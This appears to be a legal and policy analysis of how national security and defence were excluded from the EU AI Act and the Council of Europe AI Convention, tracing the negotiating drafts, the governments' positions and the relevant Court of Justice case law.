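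On 18 November 2022 the ambassadors in Coreper, including Malta's, unanimously agreed to send the text to ministers without changes. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* described the exemptions as confirming "the will of a number of Member States", which understates the support for a unanimously agreed text. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December. The Council of the EU's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), presented the exclusion as an "explicit reference" to national security, defence and military purposes, and listed it alongside points the Council had "clarified", such as the treatment of research.

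### What the leaked minutes add

The Council's drafts record what governments agreed on, and the 2021 table what some of them asked for. The ambassadors' later discussions are mostly confidential. The best source on them is *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation by the journalism group Investigate Europe based on an analysis of more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and interviews with people who were present at the negotiations.

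The article's best-known finding comes from the minutes of the 18 November 2022 meeting that approved the Council's text. France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, which the article does not date, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position.

France was probably setting a red line for the coming negotiations with Parliament. Maggiore and colleagues present the French remark as a demand to extend a military exemption to all authorities acting for national security, but the drafting history makes that unlikely. The Council's text had excluded national security for a year by then, and the version before the ambassadors that day had the broadest exclusion of any draft. The word "maintained" also fits an exclusion that was already in the text.

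The list of allies probably matters more than the quotation. France and the eight others have about 43% of the EU's population, so under the Council's 65% population rule they could have blocked any deal that gave up the exclusion. They might not have voted down the entire AI Act over it, but Parliament's negotiators had to take the possibility seriously. Sweden and the Czech Republic had wanted a broad exclusion since 2021, well before France's remark, so they were not simply following France.

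Much of the investigation is about the police, whose work the Act covers, and so has little to do with Article 2(3). The positions it reports from the autumn of 2023 include these:

- Spain, which held the Presidency, defended predictive policing in October as an important tool. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban a month later.
- France wrote on 24 November that police should still be able to search for people by visible signs of religious or political belief, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.
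- France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted to lengthen the list of crimes for which police may use live facial recognition.
- Greece demanded that prisons and border zones be left out of any ban.

These episodes show that the governments pressing for the exclusion were also pressing for looser rules inside the Act. France's delegation also made an economic argument, warning on 15 November 2023 that companies might move to places "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act did not allow wider use of the technologies.

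There is less evidence from Parliament's side. An unnamed source in Parliament who took part in the negotiations told Maggiore and colleagues, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." An unnamed lawyer from the European People's Party, the main centre-right group, criticized Article 2(3) as contrary to fundamental rights and European law. The first remark is credible because it fits the change in the text and other reports of the talks. But neither person explains what Parliament offered or when it conceded, and there are no minutes that would show this.

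The article also concludes that police could now freely aim AI surveillance at climate demonstrations if they had national-security concerns. This is the journalists' reading of the law and doesn't come from the minutes. It overstates the exclusion, because a police operation that also serves ordinary law enforcement is not "exclusively" for national security.

### What Parliament gave up in December 2023

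Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. Parliament seems to have left the Commission's sentence on military systems unchanged, so it entered the talks without an exclusion for national security.

Parliament and the governments were still far apart that autumn. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) names the exceptions for law enforcement and national security, particularly their effect on the ban on live biometric surveillance, as one of two issues that stalled negotiations in the final month. EPIC is a US privacy group that had endorsed ECNL's proposal. *Landmark AI Deal*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that Parliament wanted strict limits while governments "led by France" insisted on a broad exemption for any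 system used for military or defence purposes.

The last round began on 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December. Spain wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections and before Hungary took over the Presidency that July. An anonymous official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted and reached the banned practices only at 6 a.m., after a night of talks. According to Agence Europe, the negotiators spent Friday, 8 December, on the bans and national security, and the result was a "victory" for the Council on security issues.

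Parliament accepted an exclusion for national security that also covered outside contractors, and it gave up a complete ban on live facial recognition by police, allowing it for purposes such as preventing terrorist attacks. It did obtain safeguards on police use, including authorisation by a court or independent authority, registration in a European database and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. The anonymous official counted the authorisation as an achievement. It would have made sense for Parliament to concede the exclusion and concentrate on the police, who deal with far more people than intelligence services do, but no published account confirms that it made such a trade.

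Parliament may also have secured the return of the word "exclusively", which was in the Commission's proposal but not in the Council's position. The final article includes it, so the clause looks like a compromise between the Commission's wording and the Council's list of purposes. None of the published accounts identifies who asked for the word.

This history also explains the mismatch between recital 24 and the article. The recital is the Council's 2022 text with few changes, written for an article without "exclusively". The negotiators put the word back into the article but did not adjust the recital. This supports the looser reading of "exclusively", though a court could answer that the negotiators must have meant something by restoring the word.

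It's less clear when the final wording took shape, but the negotiators most likely settled the substance in December. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* already described an exemption for national security that included external contractors. A summary of the deal in the law journal eucrim differs from the final article, probably because it was loosely worded. It applied "exclusively" only to military and defence systems and treated national security separately, as a power of the member states that the Act should not affect, whereas the final article mentions national security in both clauses. The negotiators may instead have added it to the main clause after the deal, as Bertuzzi said just afterwards that some articles had no agreed text yet and that at least four weeks of technical work remained.

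I found no serious attempt in the public record to reopen the exclusion before the final votes. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that Coreper approved the deal on 2 February 2024 and quotes a source saying there were few last-minute changes. The objections France and Germany raised that winter were about the rules for the most powerful AI systems, because they thought those rules would hurt their own companies. The European Parliament then approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Its members were voting on the whole law, so the result is weak evidence of how many of them favoured the exclusion in Article 2(3).

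### Amendments since 2024

The EU reopened the Act for amendment soon after adopting it but did not change the exclusion in Article 2(3). In April 2026 the Presidency asked governments for flexibility on five topics in its talks with Parliament. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) lists among them a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and the deadline for national "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. The law that followed in July added the ban, which is subject to the same exclusion as the rest of the Act.

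## Who wanted national security out of the Convention?

EU governments did most to take national security out of the Convention. The first draft, from June 2022, excluded national defence but covered national security. By October, the Council of the EU was considering whether to tell the Commission to seek an exclusion for national security too. The United States reportedly argued for keeping national security in, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from interviews published 20 months after the talks ended, and states did most of the drafting in private.

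### The zero draft of June 2022

The CAI's chair circulated the zero draft on 30 June 2022. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) would have required parties to apply the treaty to AI systems throughout their lifecycle, whether a public body or a company ran them. It excluded only systems "used for purposes related to national defense", so the treaty would have bound intelligence services like any other public authority.

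Article 8 instead listed national security as one of several reasons for restricting certain procedural rights. These included the rights to know that an AI system had informed a decision about you, to have a human review that decision, and to get an explanation of it. A government could restrict these rights only by law, and only where "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". The wording closely follows the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets states interfere with private life on much the same grounds.

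This is the usual method in human rights law. The rule applies to everyone, and a government that wants to depart from it has to justify each departure. Suppose an intelligence service used AI to choose people for surveillance. Under the zero draft it could have kept this from them, if a law allowed the secrecy and the secrecy was necessary. But the service would still have needed a legal basis for the system, an assessment of its risks and trained staff. The draft also banned public authorities from using AI to identify people by biometrics such as their faces, and Article 8 gave no exception to that ban. (The ban did not survive. The final treaty only requires each party to assess whether it needs one.)

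### What states told the drafters

The Council of Europe's secretariat collected written comments on the Convention's zero draft in September 2022. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, later published them. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists seven member states (Andorra, Azerbaijan, Malta, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom) and one observer, Japan, but not the United States.

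Japan found the scope article "unclear and too broad". It doubted that anyone could sharply separate military from other purposes while a system was still in design or development, since AI is generally dual-use. It also asked what "national defense" meant compared with "national security", which it considered the broader term. The draft already exempted intelligence services if the two terms meant the same thing, but covered them if "national defense" was narrower.

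EU institutions read the exclusion more narrowly. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (August 2022) listed only one exclusion in the draft, for AI systems relating to national defence. Two months later, the Czech Presidency wrote that the treaty's scope included national security.

Sweden's comments on the zero draft are surprising given its position on the AI Act. In 2021 it had asked for the Act to exclude "activities concerning national security and defence", yet it made no comment on the scope of the zero draft. Its only remark about security concerned the preamble, which referred to a "proper balance" between human rights and "various economic, security and other interests". Sweden asked the drafters to clarify this and suggested that human rights might rank above the other interests.

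The Council of Europe's drafters moved in that direction. In the next version, they replaced the balance with a need to "ensure respect for human rights" while taking the other interests into account, and by July 2023 they had removed the passage. The preamble therefore became somewhat stronger on human rights while EU governments were trying to narrow the treaty's scope.

Only two of the eight governments, Malta and Sweden, belong to the EU. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Commission wrote to EU governments in August 2022 and told them not to engage further in the negotiations. This probably explains why there were only two, so the silence of the other 25 is poor evidence that they were happy with the draft. Sweden may also have expected to deal with national security through the EU's negotiating mandate.

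### The Czech Presidency's two options

The Commission wanted to negotiate the Convention for the whole EU. Under EU law, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope, a power known as exclusive competence. The Commission argued that the Convention met this test because it would overlap heavily with the planned AI Act.

National security was an obstacle because the EU's founding treaties leave it to each member state. As long as the Convention covered intelligence services, part of it seemed to fall under the authority of national governments rather than the EU.

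Officials from the member states discussed the Commission's request on 8 September and sent in written comments a week later. The Czech Presidency then worked with the Council's lawyers on two versions of the mandate. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), dated 7 October, sets them out:

- **Option A** accepted that the treaty would cover national security. It added a recital that national security "should remain the sole responsibility of each Member State", and described the subject of the talks as falling partly to the EU and partly to its members. The Commission and the governments would have to cooperate closely and present a united front.
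- **Option B** aimed to take national security out of the treaty. The Commission would seek a text consistent with the AI Act, "including as regards the scope". The Presidency spelled out that the Convention should therefore not address national security, contrary to the zero draft. Option B had no recital on national security and no reference to shared powers.

Both options protected governments' control over their intelligence services. Under Option A, the CAI could still write rules for those services, and EU governments would have a say in them, though they might disagree about how strict the rules should be. Under Option B, the CAI would not write any rules for intelligence services.

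The Czech Presidency argued for Option B on the grounds that the AI Act excluded national security. In October 2022 only the Council's own drafts of the Act did so, and the Presidency had also written the most recent of those. Under Option B, the Commission would therefore have sought a national-security exclusion in a treaty for 46 states and several outsiders before EU governments had secured one in their own law.

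### What the Council adopted

The Council adopted the mandate on 21 November 2022, two days before the CAI's next scheduled meeting. The main text of *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (Council of the European Union, 2022) follows Option A. Article 2 contains the clause on shared powers. Recital 10 states that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state and that member states define their own "essential security interests", but that this doesn't release them from EU law.

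However, the key wording in Option B was in the negotiating directives, which the Council put in an addendum that the published decision does not include. The published decision therefore doesn't show whether the Council also instructed the Commission to match the AI Act's scope. The Council could have combined the two, since a recital about who is responsible for national security doesn't conflict with an instruction to keep national security out of the treaty.

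Drawing on an interview, Hoxtell writes that the Commission received no mandate to include national security in the negotiations. This could mean that the Commission had to stay silent and leave the subject to national governments, as in Option A, or that it had to oppose any coverage. Hoxtell's summary table refers to the Commission's "demands for national security exemptions", which suggests active opposition. The addendum would show whether those demands came from the Council's instructions or from the Commission's own reading of the AI Act negotiations.

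The Commission objected to the mandate for a different reason. In a statement of 16 November, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission called it "legally incorrect" to limit its authority to matters of exclusive EU competence and said it wanted authority over everything within the EU's powers. It also argued that the Council could not limit the freedom of the EU's treaty partners to decide what the talks would cover.

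The Commission went on to claim, without mentioning national security, that judging by the zero draft, the entire treaty might fall within EU rather than member-state competence. That claim is hard to reconcile with a draft that covered intelligence services, but much easier to defend for a treaty that leaves them out. The Commission therefore had an institutional reason to want national security excluded, because national governments would then have nothing left to negotiate or ratify on their own. No published document shows that Commission officials reasoned this way, but the outcome fit their interest, since the EU joined the treaty in 2026 without its member states.

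### Drafting in private

From early 2023, a group open only to states drafted the text. According to Statewatch, again citing Euractiv, the United States asked for this so that countries' positions would not become public. The CAI took no formal decision on the request, but the secretariat recorded one in the minutes. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the secretariat had acted under US pressure, because it wanted the United States to sign the Convention.

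Government officials gave Hoxtell a more ordinary explanation, that negotiating positions had been leaking and a smaller group would work faster and speak more frankly. The group also classified its documents, so the organisations that attended the plenary meetings could not show them to their own members. The public drafts don't identify which government proposed which words, a gap in the record that the United States helped to create and that obscures its own position.

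The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) was the first full text from this process. Its scope article did not exclude national security or defence, but its chapter on principles such as transparency and accountability allowed exceptions for both, as well as for public safety, health and the prevention of crime. A government could use only the exceptions that its domestic law and international obligations already permitted.

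The July draft had the widest coverage of any published draft. It would have covered even the armed forces, although the Council of Europe's Statute keeps defence outside the organisation's remit. But the chair had written the scope article and the exceptions with the secretariat's help, and asterisks beside them showed that the committee had not yet discussed them. The draft is therefore better evidence of where the chair thought the talks could start than of what governments would accept.

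### The four versions of December 2023

The next published draft, dated 18 December 2023, recorded the results of the second reading. It contained one clause on national defence, which excluded defence from the treaty, and four alternative clauses on national security, labelled A, A2, B and C (unrelated to the Czech Presidency's options). All four would have let governments avoid at least some of the treaty's obligations on national security grounds.

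The table compares the four versions with the final Article 3(2), which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024.

| Version | What it exempts | Must the interest be "essential"? | Who decides? | Is lawful conduct a condition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | AI used "to protect" national security interests | Yes | Not specified | Yes ("if") |
| A2 | AI in activities that "seek to protect" them | Yes | Not specified | Yes ("if") |
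| B | Measures "necessary to protect" them | No | The government itself | Unclear ("consistent with") |
| C | Activities "necessary to protect" them, for chosen provisions | Yes | Not specified | Yes ("if") |
| Final text | Activities "related to the protection of" them | No | Not specified | Probably not ("with the understanding that") |

Version B gave governments the most discretion. It protected a government's ability to take any measures it "determines are necessary", wording much like that of the security exceptions in trade agreements. Another party could hardly object that a measure was unnecessary, because the government's own judgement was the test, but could still object that the measure broke international law.

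Version C was closest to the zero draft. A government could restrict particular provisions where its activities were necessary for an essential interest, but the rest of the treaty would still apply. For example, an intelligence service might not have to tell people that it had used AI to assess them, but might still have to document the system and check it for errors. In versions A and A2, the government could set aside the whole treaty for that activity.

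The word "essential" would have mattered for routine work. An intelligence service might use one AI system to look for terrorists in airline passenger data and another to screen applicants for cleaning jobs at its headquarters. The first would probably protect an essential national security interest. Whether the second would is debatable, so under versions A, A2 and C someone could have argued that the treaty applied to it. In the final text, the screening only has to be "related to" protecting national security, which it clearly is.

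If the service searched the passenger data in a way that violated human rights law, it would lose the exemption under versions A, A2 and C, which made lawful conduct a condition. The government would then owe the treaty's ordinary duties, including giving the people affected a way to complain. Under the final text, the service would probably keep the exemption despite the violation.

Governments would probably resist a strict condition because someone would have to examine whether an activity was lawful before deciding if it qualified for the exemption. That would mean looking into the operations that governments wanted to keep outside the treaty. This is only a guess about their motives, since the drafting group's discussions are not public.

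### Which words survived

The final text is closest to version A. It keeps the opening, that a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty, and the references to international law, human rights, and democratic institutions and processes. But it drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". It also widens the exemption from AI used "to protect" national security to activities "related to" its protection. Negotiators made these changes in less than three months, between the December draft and the end of the talks on 14 March 2024.

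The final text also differs from version A in two smaller ways. It no longer lists foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence as examples, which probably changes nothing, because both are plainly related to national security. And where version A required respect for "democratic institutions and processes", the final text refers to a party's respect for *its* democratic institutions and processes. An intelligence service that used AI to interfere in a foreign election would have had trouble complying with version A. The final wording doesn't cover that case, though other rules of international law might.

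Hoxtell describes the "understanding" about international law as a victory for civil society, which had campaigned against a blanket exemption. It may have been a victory compared with an exemption that mentioned no law, but it was a loss compared with the December draft, because all four versions already referred to international law and three made compliance a condition. The campaigners helped keep the reference in the text, but it ended up with less legal force.

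The defence clause also became broader. The December version excluded AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence", so the exclusion depended on the system's purpose. The final version excludes "matters relating to national defence", the phrase in the Council of Europe's Statute. If a defence ministry used AI to sort soldiers' housing applications, it would be harder under the final wording to argue that this was ordinary administration and so not excluded.

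The final text doesn't adopt any one version in full. It most resembles version A, and is at least as favourable to governments on each of the three main points. It doesn't require an essential interest, and it probably doesn't make lawful conduct a condition. It also doesn't specify who decides whether an activity concerns national security, so in practice the government will usually decide first.

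### Did the United States want national security covered?

According to Hoxtell, US officials argued that the treaty should cover national security, but eventually accepted that "the EU and other states" would not change their position. Hoxtell reports two reasons for the US position. One was that if the treaty covered national security, governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security agencies. The other was that if the treaty was to become a global standard, countries that respected human rights shouldn't be the ones making exceptions in the name of national security.

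Although it may seem odd for the country with the largest intelligence budget, the United States' position on national security fits with its effort to narrow the treaty elsewhere. It insisted that it could accept binding rules only for governments' use of AI and not for private companies, and it largely got its way. If the treaty was mainly going to regulate governments, exempting their security agencies would remove some of the uses of AI that most threaten human rights.

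The drafts give Hoxtell's account some support. National security was still within the treaty's scope in July 2023 and was being removed by December, so the United States had something to concede. Both drafts also contained bracketed text, which states had not agreed on, that condemned or expressed concern about "some States" using AI for repression and unlawful surveillance. The final preamble includes a milder version. This wording matches the US aim, as Hoxtell describes it, of setting democracies apart from rivals such as China, but the drafts don't show who proposed it.

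There are also reasons for caution:

- The written record from 2022 contains no US comments, and Statewatch's account of US pressure is about secrecy and doesn't mention a US view on national security.
- Hoxtell attributes the US position to two interviews. The sentence reporting that the United States gave way cites only the text of the treaty.
- People who describe a negotiation afterwards tend to remember their own side's position as the principled one.
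- The argument about China is weak. A government that intended to ignore the treaty could ratify it anyway, as it would face no court and no fines.

The December draft also casts doubt on whether the United States was fighting for full coverage of national security. If it had been, one might expect the draft to include a fifth version with no exemption. Since there isn't one, US officials had either given up by then or were asking for something less, such as an exemption with strict conditions. Version A, which used an "if" to make the exemption conditional, would have served the reported US goals fairly well. I think the United States was likely willing to accept some coverage of national security, but it is less clear that it pushed hard for full coverage.

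The evidence about the EU is stronger. Option B shows that EU governments considered removing national security from the treaty as early as October 2022, and four of Hoxtell's interviews describe the subject as a major point of dispute. EU governments also held 27 of the 46 votes in the CAI, while the United States had none. The "other states" Hoxtell mentions remain unidentified. The United Kingdom and Turkey have large security services and might have been among them, but nothing published on the drafting group's work confirms this.

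If Hoxtell is right, the United States would have signed a treaty that covered at least some national security work, but European governments refused. This account applies only to the Biden administration, which negotiated and signed the treaty. The United States has not ratified it.

### The Convention at the end of 2026

The Convention is still not in force because it lacks the five ratifications it needs, three of which must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

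The EU's decision to join alone makes this slightly harder. Its 27 members make up more than half of the Council of Europe, and under the current plan none of them will ratify. Of the other 19 countries, the Dutch treaty database lists 15 as signatories, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The latest to sign was Albania, on 15 June 2026. The database does not list Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia or Turkey, although Azerbaijan and Turkey commented on the zero draft. The remaining signatories are the EU and five countries from outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

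The European Parliament consented to the EU joining the Council of Europe treaty on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of the European Union completed the process on 21 April. Recital 4 of its *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) keeps the wording of the 2025 draft, including the instruction that the Commission not discuss national security in the conference of the parties.

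The Commission itself proposed this silence in June 2025. Its proposal, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265* reproduces, contains the same instruction to stay out of national security altogether, and also confirms the Commission's claim that only the EU should join. Officials from the member states examined the proposal at two meetings that summer and, according to the Council of the European Union, requested no changes. In 2022, by contrast, governments had imposed limits on the Commission, which objected that its mandate covered too little.

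How much the silence matters depends on voting rules that the parties have yet to adopt, which they must do by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Suppose the treaty starts with five parties, and the EU gets the 27 votes it wants while the others have one each. Norway then proposes a recommendation on what the "understanding" in Article 3(2) requires, and the EU abstains. The proposal fails if it needs a majority of all 31 votes, even with the support of the other four parties. If only votes cast count, four countries could settle the conference's view of national security without the EU.

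Because the rules require consensus, any one party could also block the EU from getting 27 votes. If member states then joined alongside the EU, as the fallback allows, each could choose whether to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. Recital 4 is addressed to the Commission, so it would not directly stop those governments from raising national security in the conference.

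## Did existing law require the exclusions?

Existing law mostly didn't require the exclusions. EU law allowed lawmakers to leave national security out of the AI Act but didn't force them to, and no Council of Europe rule required the national-security exemption in the Convention. Governments have a better case on defence, because the EU probably couldn't have regulated how armies fight, and the Council of Europe's founding treaty keeps national defence outside the organisation's remit. But both defence exclusions go further than those limits required.

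### What Article 4(2) leaves to governments

The governments' main argument for the AI Act's exclusion rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The article requires the EU to respect its members' "essential State functions", including protecting their territory, maintaining law and order and safeguarding national security. In 2009, the Lisbon Treaty added a final sentence that makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state.

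That sentence could mean that EU law does not apply when a government acts to protect national security. If so, the AI Act could never have covered intelligence services, and the exclusion only restated existing law. It could also mean, more narrowly, that each government decides how to protect its country but must follow EU law when the means it chooses fall under an EU rule.

EU product law has long worked in the second way. The EU's lift safety directive, for example, exempts lifts specially designed for military or police purposes, but an ordinary lift has to comply even if only an intelligence service uses it. The AI Act grew out of this kind of law, so lawmakers could have treated ordinary AI products the same way. Software reveals more about an agency's work than a lift does, which may be a good reason for a wider exemption, but that reason doesn't come from Article 4(2).

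Article 4(2) also lists law and order alongside national security, yet the AI Act regulates the police. Governments can answer that the article makes only national security the sole responsibility of member states, so the comparison doesn't settle whether existing law required the exclusion. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the military exclusion as "justified" by Article 4(2), a word that fits a choice at least as well as an obligation.

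### The data retention rulings

The Court of Justice had already considered how far Article 4(2) goes in two judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned UK rules that required phone and internet companies to hand traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. Such data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to store this data for all their customers.

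The e-Privacy Directive, a 2002 EU law, requires these companies to keep communications confidential. According to the press summary from the Court of Justice (CJEU), several governments argued that the directive didn't apply because the national laws served national security, which Article 4(2) made their sole responsibility.

The Court rejected the argument. The directive excludes the state's own security activities, but it also allows governments to restrict confidentiality for national security under certain conditions. Those conditions would be pointless if every such restriction were outside the directive. The national laws also imposed duties on companies, whose handling of data the directive regulates. Article 4(2) didn't change this, since a national-security aim alone is not enough to make EU law inapplicable.

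The Court said, however, that the directive doesn't apply when an agency collects the data itself without imposing duties on the companies. The agency must then comply only with national law, including the constitution, and with the European Convention on Human Rights.

Even where EU law applied, governments kept considerable discretion. Digital Watch's *CJEU rules bulk data collection by EU national agencies illegal* reports that governments may not routinely make companies keep or transfer everyone's data, but may order general retention when there is a serious threat to national security. Such an order may last only as long as strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

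Part of *La Quadrature du Net* concerned a French law that allowed the government to make companies run automated analysis, something close to AI, on their customers' data to detect possible terrorist links. The Court permitted this only during a serious threat to national security. It also required that the criteria be reliable and non-discriminatory, and that a person re-examine each match before the authorities acted on it. So the Court applied EU law to a national-security algorithm six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Article 4(2) puts such systems beyond the EU's reach.

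Two judgments from 2022 added less. In April, in a case that began with an Irish murder conviction, the Court refused to let governments treat serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security. In September, in *VD and SR*, it ruled against a French law that made companies keep everyone's traffic data for a year to help investigate insider dealing, which had little to do with national security. Maggiore and colleagues wrongly describe rulings from 2020 and 2022 as finding that French telecoms companies had broken EU law. The rulings were about the laws that made companies keep the data.

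### Does the AI Act's exclusion conflict with the rulings?

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, goes further and argues that the rulings count against the exclusion itself. Vogiatzoglou reads them as limiting the national-security exception to purely governmental action, so that once a government involves private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies and the Court can review what happens. The AI Act excludes national-security systems whoever runs them, including contractors. Vogiatzoglou concludes that this "arguably" contradicts the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act because it is part of the EU's primary law, at the same level as the treaties.

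How well this works depends on what the company does for the agency:

- **A phone company runs a pattern-finding system on its customers' data because the government orders it to.** This is nearly the French case. The 2020 rulings still apply through telecoms and data protection law, and the AI Act's exclusion doesn't switch those laws off.
- **A contractor runs a system on data that the agency supplies.** A private company is handling the data, which points towards EU law. But the company has agreed to do a job, whereas the telecoms companies were under a legal duty to act against their own customers' confidentiality.
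- **A company sells software that the agency runs on its own computers.** After delivery only the state is acting, so the Court's distinction seems to leave the agency's use to national law.

The last arrangement is common, and Vogiatzoglou's other work shows why it is a problem for the argument. In *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024) discuss Pegasus, spyware that gives its user complete access to a target's phone. They criticise the Court's approach for relying too heavily on the role of private companies and overlooking such tools. They propose that EU law should apply according to whose data is affected, regardless of who conducts the surveillance. The proposal is attractive, but there would be much less need for it if the 2020 rulings already covered an agency that buys a tool and uses it alone.

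A company that sells software to an intelligence service, however, is doing business in the EU's market, and the rulings suggest that EU law can regulate its side of the transaction. They therefore support the view that the AI Act could have covered these sales, but Vogiatzoglou's argument requires the stronger claim that the Act had to cover them.

### A legislature may regulate less than it could

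The obvious reply to Vogiatzoglou is that the EU is allowed, but not obliged, to harmonise product rules. It had no general law on AI before 2024, and that broke no treaty. If lawmakers were free not to regulate AI, it is hard to see why the law they chose to pass had to cover the systems that intelligence services buy.

The Court's reasoning supports this reply. In 2006 it considered a deal under which airlines passed passenger data to the United States. The data protection law of the time excluded processing for state security in general terms, and the Court accepted that the transfers were outside that law, even though private airlines made them. In 2020 the Court didn't overrule that judgment. It explained that the older law drew no distinction according to who processed the data, while the e-Privacy Directive required one. The AI Act's exclusion, which applies "regardless of the type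 of entity", is worded much more like the one in the older law.

Vogiatzoglou's position still has some merit. The 2006 judgment came before the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding in 2009, and the Court has since protected privacy more firmly. It might object to lawmakers using a broad exclusion to keep private surveillance contractors outside the Charter's reach. But the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and it expressly neither extends the scope of that law nor creates new powers. The Court would have to find a duty to legislate in the Charter despite these limits.

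An anonymous lawyer in the European Parliament gave Maggiore and colleagues a more dramatic objection, that France could ask the Chinese government to take satellite pictures and sell France the data. Under the output clause, the AI Act might well not apply to such a deal if AI analysed the pictures abroad. This shows how wide the exclusion is, which is a reason to dislike it but doesn't necessarily make it illegal.

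Governments also acted as though existing law did not require the exclusions. According to Verfassungsblog, the draft e-Privacy Regulation, whose wording they reused in the AI Act, was a response to the Court's 2020 rulings. If Article 4(2) had already kept private contractors outside EU law, governments would not have needed new wording to avoid those rulings.

Member states could also have protected their powers with a narrower clause. The proposed EU Space Act is "without prejudice" to their responsibility for national security. According to Stanford Law School's *The EU Space Act* (2026), this wording lets them exempt activities that serve national security. France had asked for similar wording in its published comments on the AI Act. With such a clause alone, a government would have had to explain why a particular AI rule interfered with its responsibilities, an explanation that the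 AI Act's main exclusion clause does not require.

Existing law therefore permitted the AI Act's national-security exclusion but did not require it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) calls the exclusion's scope "a political choice", which seems right. A court could still disagree, but the deadline for asking the Court of Justice directly to annul the Act passed in autumn 2024. A challenge would now have to start in a national court, probably brought by someone who claims that a contractor's system harmed them.

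Such a case would more likely narrow the exclusion than overturn it. In the Court's view, a threat to national security is genuine and either present or foreseeable, while public security involves the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime. A government that scanned every train station for years, with no particular threat in mind, would have trouble justifying the scanning as a national-security measure.

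The line is hard to apply. EU law also defines *public* security to include threats to essential services and even "a risk to military interests", as Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou point out. A test based on how soon a threat might materialise does not help a company decide whether a product it is about to sell must comply, because the threat may not exist yet.

### Could the EU have regulated military AI?

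Article 4(2) mentions protecting a state's territory but not defence as such, so it only partly justifies the military exclusion. The Act also cites the EU's common defence policy, and the treaties do bar the EU from adopting legislation under that policy. Member states make the decisions, nearly always unanimously, and the Court of Justice has little jurisdiction over them. The bar on legislation would have applied to a regulation on how armies may select targets, whatever lawmakers called it.

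But some EU law does apply to the armed forces. In 2000 the Court ruled in *Kreil* that Germany had broken EU law by excluding women from almost all armed posts in its military. In July 2021, while governments were discussing the AI Act, the Court ruled in a Slovenian soldier's case over overtime pay for guard duty that EU working-time law can apply to soldiers. It does not apply during actual military operations or operational training, among other exceptions. By analogy, the Act might have covered an army's software for sorting job applications, even though it couldn't cover targeting software.

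The treaties' exception for arms sales is also narrower than the AI Act's exclusion. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a government may take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of or trade in arms. The government has to invoke this exception, and the Court reads it strictly. In 2012 the Court considered a case in which the Finnish military had bought a turntable for testing electronic warfare equipment without an open tender. It held that military use didn't justify skipping the tender unless the turntable was specially designed, or substantially modified, for military purposes.

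On that approach, an army that bought a commercial translation program would get no exemption for it, whereas the AI Act excludes the army's use of the program. So the treaties probably required the military exclusion for combat and other operations, but only permitted it for administration and for ordinary software that armies buy. Lawmakers may still have had sensible reasons to exclude both kinds of use, since the same logistics program can serve a barracks and a battlefield.

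### The Council of Europe's defence clause

Neither Article 4(2) nor the Court of Justice's case law binds the Council of Europe, whose limits come from its own Statute. Article 1(d) of the 1949 Statute puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the organisation's scope, and the Convention's defence exclusion repeats the phrase. Article 1(d) doesn't mention national security.

It would be a stretch to read "national defence" in the Council of Europe's Statute as including the work of intelligence services. The European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council produced in November 1950, only 18 months after the Statute, uses the term "national security" in several articles. The Council's members evidently had that term available and chose a different one for the Statute.

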